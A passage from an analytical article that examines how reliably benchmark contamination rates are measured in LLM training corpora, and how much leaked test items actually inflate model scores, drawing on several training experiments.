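$$1 - (1-\alpha)^k$$

| False-alarm rate per pair | 1 candidate | 100 candidates | 500 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 5.5% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |
| 1.4% | 1.4% | 76% | 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 0.3% | 26% | 78% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 5% | 22% |

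If each problem is checked against 100 candidates, a false-alarm rate of 1.4% per candidate would be enough to produce the 75.9% rate for CodeForces without any real duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues checked up to 100 texts in each of five datasets, or up to 500 per problem. With 500 candidates, a false-alarm rate below 0.3% would be enough.

Gemini 3 Flash, the main judge, made some errors when tested on hand-sorted pairs. On MBPP, it wrongly accepted 5.5% of the pairs in which the training text solves only part of the benchmark task, and 4.5% of the unrelated pairs. On CodeForces, it wrongly accepted 4.3% of the partial solutions and none of the pairs that were unrelated or only shared a technique.

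These tests are much too small to show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.3%. For that, Spiesberger and colleagues would need well over a thousand non-matching pairs with no false alarms. The CodeForces test had only 23 pairs of each kind, so 4.3% is one pair, and no errors in 23 pairs is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The MBPP test had 20 pairs of each kind, and the judge labelled each pair ten times. Its 4.5% is nine wrong labels out of 200, which could all come from one pair.

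The small model trained on Gemini's CodeForces labels was tested on more pairs. It accepted 3 of 384 non-duplicates (0.8%) and missed 21 of 128 duplicates (16%). Its precision was 97%, but a quarter of the test pairs were duplicates, a far higher share than among real candidates. If one candidate in a hundred is a duplicate, the same error rates give a precision of 52%, so nearly half the accepted pairs would be wrong.

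Spiesberger and colleagues then had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, re-examine selected matches. They don't report an error rate for this check, which matters most for the final result. We also can't multiply the two judges' error rates together, because Gemini 3 Pro saw the first judge's reasoning along with each pair. It was warned that the reasoning might be wrong, but it may still have repeated some of the same mistakes.

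The process checked 500 candidates for each of 468 problems, or 234,000 in all, and confirmed 1,150 of them (0.5%). Even if every confirmed pair were wrong, the false-alarm rate after all the checks could not exceed 0.5%. A rate of 0.8% would have produced about 1,800 false alarms, so either Gemini 3 Pro removed many of them or the small model does better on typical candidates than it did in the test.

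But a limit of 0.5% is not low enough to show whether the confirmed pairs are real duplicates or false alarms. If 1,150 false alarms fell on the 468 problems at random, they would mark 91% of them. The confirmed pairs cover about 76%, so they are more concentrated than random false alarms would be. Real duplicates would be concentrated too, but so would false alarms if some problems trigger more of them than others.

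The next table shows how the CodeForces rate would change if a given share of the confirmed pairs were wrong and the wrong pairs were spread randomly across the problems.

| Share of confirmed pairs that are wrong | Corrected CodeForces rate (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75.9% |
| 3% | 74% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 25% | 55% |
| 50% | 18% |

The estimated contamination rate barely changes if Gemini 3 Pro's confirmations are as reliable as the small model's test suggests, but it falls sharply if half of them are wrong. Two people could reduce this uncertainty in a few days by reading 200 of the 1,150 pairs.

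Spiesberger and colleagues argue that their figures are lower bounds, partly because they left pre-training data unsearched. Another reason is that Gemini 3 Flash missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem covers the benchmark problem as a special case. They say such pairs are more common than the partial solutions that the model wrongly accepts.

The comparison on test pairs leaves out unrelated texts, which make up nearly all the candidates. Suppose a problem has three real duplicates among its 500 candidates and the judge misses 30% of duplicates. It will miss all three less than 3% of the time, so these errors barely lower the item rate. But a false-alarm rate of 0.3% adds one or two wrong matches per problem on average, even for problems with no duplicates. A judge whose errors on the test pairs are mostly missed duplicates can therefore still raise the item rate.

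The lower-bound claim is safe for MBPP. The closest match alone gave a rate of about 90%. Even if "closest match" means five candidates, one from each dataset, each with a false-alarm rate of 5.5%, correcting for false alarms still leaves about 87%. For CodeForces, the closest match gave 28.4%. With a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, the corrected figure is about 25% for one candidate and 11% for five, before allowing for misses. The 75.9% figure may well be too low for all of Olmo 3's data, but calling it a lower bound requires an error rate for the final check.

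### Many matches from one source

The formulas above assume that matches are independent, but test questions often appear together in the same file. Suppose a corpus contains exactly one copy of each of the 164 HumanEval problems, and we search a random 1% of its files. If each copy is in a different file, the search finds one or two problems on average. If all the copies are in one file, the search has a 99% chance of finding none and a 1% chance of giving a contamination rate of 100%.

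Something like this happened to GSM8K, as the 2025 rates in the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* show.

| Benchmark | 2025-05 | 2025-08 | 2025-13 | 2025-18 | 2025-21 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.0% | 0.8% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |
| MGSM | 5.6% | 1.6% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 72.8% | 6.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| MATH-500 | 0.6% | 7.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 8.2% |
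| MMLU | 13.5% | 9.0% | 12.1% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 9.2% |

GSM8K's contamination rate was 0.7%, 74.2% and 7.3% in three successive snapshots. The Wilson interval for the first rate is 0.3% to 1.4%, and the second rate is about fifty times the upper end of that interval. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not from the choice of web pages.

The bulletin doesn't explain the jump. MGSM consists of the first 250 questions of GSM8K's test set with translations into other languages, and the two benchmarks have almost the same rate in the 2025-21 snapshot. This suggests that the snapshot included a large part of GSM8K's test set, perhaps from a single site, and that the next snapshot mostly missed it. This is an inference from the rates, but it would be hard to explain why many independent quotations appeared suddenly and were gone by the next snapshot.

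MGSM's rate is 72.8%, so the missing questions are spread through the test set. If a crawler had cut off a long page partway through the test set, the opening questions would have survived and MGSM's rate would be close to 100%. The source may have contained only some of the questions, or small differences in formatting may have caused the exact search to miss some of them.

The GSM8K matches in the 2025-13 snapshot probably came from a different source, most likely a partial copy of MGSM. MGSM's 35.6% is 89 questions, which would be 6.7% of GSM8K, close to the 6.9% that the bulletin lists for GSM8K. If the search used MGSM's English text, nearly all of the GSM8K matches in that snapshot are questions that also belong to MGSM. In the 2025-05 snapshot, most of the GSM8K matches are known to come from the dataset with deliberately wrong solutions.

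MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. It has three or four matches in each of four snapshots and about forty in each of the other two. These counts would result if the latter two contained a block of about 36 problems that the other four lack.

If each of 1,000 questions appeared or disappeared independently, GSM8K's rate would vary between snapshots with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is 29 points, as much as we would expect from a benchmark with one or two questions. By the same calculation, MMLU's rate, based on 1,000 sampled questions, varies as much as we would expect from about 325 independent ones, probably because its questions come from many different quiz sites and exam papers. These numbers are rough because there are only six snapshots, but the difference between the two benchmarks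 is far too large to be due to chance.

A corpus that combines all six snapshots contains everything in each one, so its GSM8K rate is at least 74.2%, the highest rate for any single snapshot. The 16% average across snapshots is therefore too low an estimate for a model trained on all of them, unless the developer's filters happen to remove the responsible pages. DCLM-baseline draws on a decade of snapshots and still has a GSM8K rate below 1%, so either no earlier snapshot had such pages or the filtering removed them.

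Clustering also makes some rates that look precise nearly useless as forecasts. All 40 QuixBugs items had matches in StarCoder's training data, which gives a Wilson interval of 91% to 100%. But one repository held the whole benchmark, and without it the rate might have been close to zero. A study could show this by reporting how many separate sources its matches come from and what the rate would be without the largest one.

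## What a contamination rate says about a model's score

A search might find 15.9% of HumanEval in a corpus, and the figure might be exactly right. The HumanEval score of a model trained on that corpus could still be honest, or several points too high. Matching text can raise a score on the items that appear in the corpus, and it can also help with the rest of the benchmark:

$$\Delta = p\,g_{\text{in}} + (1-p)\,g_{\text{out}}$$

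Here $\Delta$ is the inflation of the score, $p$ is the item rate, $g_{\text{in}}$ is the average gain on the items in the corpus, and $g_{\text{out}}$ is the average gain on the others. Both gains are relative to the same model trained without the matching text. (The estimated performance gain is a different quantity, because it compares different items in one model.)

If a model gains nothing on the items that didn't leak ($g_{\text{out}} = 0$), the contamination rate limits how much its score can be inflated. A model that would have solved 60% of the leaked items anyway can gain at most 40 points on them, so a rate of 15.9% can add at most 6.3 points to its overall score. The actual inflation may be far smaller, or it may exceed this limit if $g_{\text{out}}$ is above zero. Measuring the gain on either group of items takes an experiment in which researchers control the training data.

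### Training on nothing but the test

Yang and colleagues found some of the largest gains in an early experiment that fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on reworded GSM8K test questions. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on the original questions rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. On MMLU, the same model rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. CodeLlama, a coding version of Llama 2, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval after training on reworded Python solutions, but only to 48.2% after training on translations into C.

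These results show that a model can learn a test item's answer from a reworded copy, but they are weak evidence of what a few copies in a pre-training corpus do. For MMLU, Yang and colleagues trained on the reworded test for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. They don't state the number for GSM8K. The MMLU training set contained nothing else, so each question made up about 71 millionths of it. A 100-token question that occurs 16 times in a trillion-token corpus makes up 1.6 billionths, a share some 45,000 times smaller. The fine-tuned models also took the test straight after this training, with no further training that could make them forget the questions.

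### Copies in pre-training

In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile, with and without test items added. Adding one copy of the test set with its answers raised the SQuAD score from 9.1 to 11.5 out of 100 and MMLU accuracy from 22.9% to 23.1%. With more copies, scores on three benchmarks rose at first, then fell after about ten copies, sometimes below the clean model's score. That decline may not mean much, because there was little performance to measure. On MMLU, the models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing.

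Later experiments with larger models show a steady rise in accuracy. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, kept 10,000 out of the training data, and inserted others between 4 and 144 times at random positions. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio.

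| Parameters | Never inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the questions are enough to add 16 points for the largest model. One copy of 10,000 questions makes up only about 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training data, so even a negligible share of contaminated documents can have a large effect on scores for the leaked items.

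But developers now train most models on far more than the Chinchilla amount of 20 tokens per parameter, and the effect shrinks as the training data grows. At twice the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies of each test question gave the smallest model an 18-point advantage. At 15 times that amount, its accuracy on those questions was no longer distinguishable from its accuracy on unseen ones.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the test on a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 210 billion tokens, seven times the Chinchilla amount. Four copies added about 1 point to its score. With 144 copies it gained 19 points, compared with 43 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model in the table.

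Larger corpora may contain more copies of a benchmark question. Bordt and colleagues found that when a question overlaps heavily with their 100-billion-token web corpus, it usually does so fewer than ten times, but a corpus a hundred times larger could contain hundreds of copies. Even then, longer training seems to weaken the effect. In the 1.6-billion-parameter model's run of 32 billion tokens, 12 copies added 30 points. The same rate in the longer run of 210 billion tokens would be about 79 copies, but even 144 copies added only 19 points there. This comparison is rough because the two runs used different corpora and question formats.

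In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline. The training data for one model in each pair also included randomly chosen test items, repeated up to 256 times. A single copy raised accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and the trivia test PopQA for models trained on 100 billion tokens. The same number of copies had less effect on nearly every task for models trained on 500 billion tokens. At any number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the smaller one.

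All these tests except SQuAD and PopQA are multiple-choice, so a model needs only a slight preference for the right option to answer correctly. Writing out a full solution from memory is harder. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters on data with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved almost nothing, like models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. That is an extreme amount of contamination, as 100 copies come to 140 million tokens, or about 2% of the largest model's training data.

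The same models show that a trace of memorisation need not affect the score. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated how well a clean model could predict the text of the test set, given unlimited computing power. With a single copy of the test set in their training data, nearly all the contaminated models predicted the text better than that estimate, but they did not solve more problems.

### When the effect fades

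The advantage shrinks with more training data because models forget. Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies of benchmark questions early in a small model's training, then continued with clean text. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. When they instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, the forgetting stopped partway, so complete forgetting seems to require new text.

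They also inserted four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier Ai2 model. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. No measurable gain remained on WinoGrande (a test of what a missing word refers to) or ARC-Easy, and about 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA. The gain faded faster in a model with 1 billion parameters, roughly in proportion to its smaller size.

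Part of the mechanism is weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. The share of an update from step $t_1$ that is left at step $t_2$ is

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda)$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of what is left, and after 100,000 steps about 5% remains. In their small model, Bordt and colleagues found that forgetting was faster than this formula implies.

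They use the formula to estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. This is a heuristic, because early text also affects what a model learns later. Even by this estimate, Llama 3 405B may not have forgotten the other 90% of its data.

Timing matters in the Hubble models too. The final 1-billion-parameter model showed no measurable memorization of test items that appeared only in the first quarter of training. It memorized items that appeared only in the last quarter more strongly than items spread over the whole run. Bordt and colleagues, however, found the strongest effect for evenly spread questions. They inserted copies of every question at random positions and compared questions whose copies happened to fall early, late or evenly, so few of their "late" questions would have had every copy near the end.

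Developers usually shuffle pre-training data, so some copies of a widely copied item will appear late in training. The results for evenly spread copies are therefore a better guide to a leak in RedPajama or DCLM-Baseline than those for early insertion. Forgetting also offers little protection against leaks in post-training data, such as the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning set, because little or no training comes after that stage.

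The effect of 144 copies, the largest dose, may not disappear completely. In the OLMo 2 run, Bordt and Pawelczyk still found a statistically significant effect after five times the Chinchilla amount of further training. They also found one for the smallest dose but not for the doses in between, and they attribute this pattern to differences between the groups of questions. Those differences could also explain the effect at the largest dose.

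### Fine-tuning after the leak

Contamination that no longer affects a base model's score can affect it again after post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained existing Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens. In one version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets. The contaminated models' scores rose sharply, then fell almost to those of the clean models.

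Kocyigit and Yildirim then fine-tuned both versions on the benchmarks' training questions, but not on any test items. The contaminated models again scored higher, usually by 2 to 4 points. The same happened after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets a reward for correct answers.

Most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The difference between two independent scores near 50% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and Kocyigit and Yildirim trained each version only once. The better evidence is that almost all the gaps are in the same direction.

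After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also did better on two benchmarks that had not leaked, HumanEval and GSM-Plus. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that the models learned something general from the leaked items. The evidence from GSM-Plus is weaker because its questions are edited versions of GSM8K's and would count as contaminated under a broad definition.

Schaeffer and colleagues found almost the opposite. Fine-tuning on MATH's training problems made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because the models forgot some of what they had memorised. These models were much smaller and had been trained on the test set many more times, and the study measured how well they predicted the solutions rather than whether they answered correctly. It is unclear which pattern holds for large models.

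### Answers, wording and format

An item counts towards the item rate whether or not its answer is in the corpus. Jiang and colleagues compared inserting the test inputs alone with inserting full items, which also included the evaluation prompt and the answers. The inputs alone raised the SQuAD score by 0.7 points, and the full items raised it by 2.4. The full items also helped more on a summarisation task, but the inputs alone did better on a test of whether film reviews are positive.

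There is much less evidence that reworded test questions inflate scores when they appear in pre-training data than when they appear in fine-tuning data. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems but kept the numbers, their contaminated models' scores dropped to nearly 0%. The same happened when they changed the numbers but kept the wording. The models had memorised particular strings. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each next token more random, also lowered scores. With 1,000 copies in the training data, going from a temperature of 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40, presumably because one stray token is enough to stop a model from reproducing the memorised text.

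Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of MMLU questions, and it could not answer the original questions. Even a change of format can prevent contamination from raising a score. When WinoGrande items appeared in training as multiple-choice questions, the model did worse on the fill-in version of those items than on items it had never seen.

A contamination rate based on semantic duplicates is weak evidence that a small model's score is inflated if the model saw the duplicates only a few times. Larger models may behave differently. Bordt and colleagues left rewordings out of their experiments because they thought models of the size they could train might make too little use of related text. In the Hubble project, models trained on paraphrased biographies could still supply facts about the people in them, so a model can learn usable information from paraphrases.

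### Gains on items that never leaked

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on one half of a benchmark helps with the other half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on duplicates of half the items, with reasoning and answers written by Claude Opus 4.5, then tested it on the original items of both halves. They also tested it on a control benchmark from a related field, where accuracy should stay flat if the gain is specific to the original benchmark. The table shows accuracy in percent.

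| Training text | Half with duplicates | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
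| Reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Reworded, reordered and with new categories | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the murder mysteries, both halves gained about 20 points, so the model can't have been recalling particular solutions. It probably learned how to work through a MuSR mystery, and it might have learned just as much from new mysteries made by the same generator. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain that stays within one benchmark "shallow generalization". By their account, it can inflate a benchmark score on items that no search would flag.

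The other benchmarks give less support. Semantic duplicates barely changed the ZebraLogic score, and the most heavily altered ones lowered it by almost 9 points. Olmo 3 had already trained on copies of about half the puzzles, so neither half was really new to it. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the score on the other half by 7.2 points, but each score has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the gain could be chance.

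The controls are weak too, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28.3% on TrueDetective, where random guessing gets about 24%, so we can learn little from a flat score there. ARC-Challenge tests school science rather than logic puzzles. Only HumanEval closely resembles the benchmark it is a control for, MBPP. Semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, which looks more like a general improvement in short Python tasks than a shallow one.

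As a further check, they fine-tuned on the texts in Olmo 3's data that were most similar to the benchmark items without being duplicates. This barely changed the MuSR and MBPP scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%. But the closest texts to MuSR's mysteries were nothing like them, so for MuSR the check doesn't separate the effect of duplicates from the effect of ordinary practice on similar problems.

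They next tested an amount of contamination meant to be realistic. They mixed 500 semantic duplicates of MuSR items, four for each item in one half, into 10,000 fine-tuning examples. They trained each model for ten passes through the data and compared it with one fine-tuned only on clean examples.

| Model | Gain, half with duplicates | Gain, other half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
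| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

All six gains are statistically significant, but Olmo 3's gain on the other half depends on when the models are compared. After five passes, there was no difference between the contaminated and clean models. The gap appeared later, partly because the clean model's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Measured against the clean model's earlier score, the gain would be about 5 points. Exact copies gave Olmo 3 no gain on the other half, but they did about as well as semantic duplicates for the two Qwen models.

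Spiesberger and colleagues may also have trained on too many duplicates. They took their rate of 4 in 10,000 from MBPP's common exercises. If each of MBPP's 257 problems had duplicates at that rate, about a tenth of all the training texts would duplicate some MBPP problem, which seems implausible unless many texts match several problems at once. The model also saw 40 duplicates of each item over ten passes, all at the end of its training.

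Models pre-trained on some benchmark items have shown little or no gain on items they had not seen. Bordt and colleagues trained one model until it got over 97% of the inserted questions right. It scored 42.2% on questions they had kept out, compared with 41.9% for an uncontaminated model. The Hubble models improved slightly on unseen PopQA items and in some HellaSwag tests, but got worse on unseen WinoGrande items.

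Concentrated exposure to one benchmark can also raise a model's score on another. When Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly made ARC-Easy answers about 1% of the training data, accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 points. Searching the training data for ARC-Challenge questions would not have explained that gain.

### From a rate to points

The same contamination rate can correspond to very different amounts of score inflation. Xu and colleagues found close copies of 27.7% of MMLU questions in DCLM-Baseline. The next table shows that rate multiplied by the gains on leaked items in three of the experiments. The calculation assumes that every matched question had the same number of copies, each including the answer, and that the other questions gained nothing.

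| Experiment | Gain on leaked items (points) | Implied inflation at a rate of 27.7% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, 210 billion tokens, 4 copies | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1.5B model, 210 billion tokens, 144 copies | 19 | 5.3 |
| 1.6B model, 32 billion tokens, 4 copies | 16 | 4.3 |
| 1.6B model, 32 billion tokens, 144 copies | 43 | 12.0 |
| OLMo-7B, 4 copies, directly afterwards | 17 | 4.7 |
| OLMo-7B, 4 copies, after further training | 2 | 0.6 |

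The implied inflation ranges from 0.3 to 12 points, and the contamination rate is not enough to place a model within that range. The gains are averages over several benchmarks, so the figures for MMLU alone could differ.

Bordt and Pawelczyk list the MMLU score of the original OLMo 2 1B, which Ai2 trained on 4 trillion tokens, presumably including most of DCLM-Baseline. If the model had memorised every MMLU question that appears with its answer in DCLM-Baseline and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 42%. It scored 26.9%, barely above chance. A larger model would probably have remembered more, but for this one, having a question in the corpus was clearly not enough to ensure a correct answer. The full leak of GSM8K did not raise Olmo 3's score on that benchmark either.

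Comparing a model's scores on items that match its training data with its scores on the rest, as Riddell and colleagues did for code, can also fail to reveal inflation. Jiang and colleagues split SQuAD and a news-summary test into clean and dirty items by n-gram overlap. Their contaminated models did about equally well on both, and they warn that this doesn't prove a model is unaffected. But they had added every item to those models' training data, including the ones labeled clean. The overlap figures are the same for the contaminated and uncontaminated models, so the split seems to reflect only the original corpus.

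### From an open corpus to other models

A rate for a published corpus applies to a model only if the model trained on that text, and many models train on only part of it. Bordt and Pawelczyk's 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 200 billion of DCLM-Baseline's 3.7 trillion tokens, so a question with a single copy in the corpus had roughly a 5% chance of being in its training data. Developers may also filter the corpus first. Before training the Hubble models, Wei, Godbole and colleagues removed 7,540 documents that matched the items they planned to insert. Others repeat pages, as the Olmo 3 team did, which increases the number of times a model trains on any benchmark item in those pages without changing the item rate.

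*What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) searched a 55-billion-token sample of FineWeb, an open web corpus, and found that 2% to 3% of its benchmark items shared a 13-gram with the sample. Most matches were source pages such as WikiHow articles. The project's own model did not assign higher probabilities to the correct answers after a benchmark's release, or after years in which the sample had more overlap. This is fairly good evidence that leaks had little effect on that model, but it isn't evidence about models trained on other data. The effect of leaks is even harder to judge when the training corpus is closed.

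*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark test sets have entered the training data of recent base models, and that some models can state grading rules that their task instructions don't contain. When asked to list its instructions for a musical harmony task, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that a hidden test checks. Those ranges are also in harmony textbooks, so this example alone doesn't prove the model had seen the test. Because the test is hidden, the model's training data could contain a copy even if a search of every open corpus found none.
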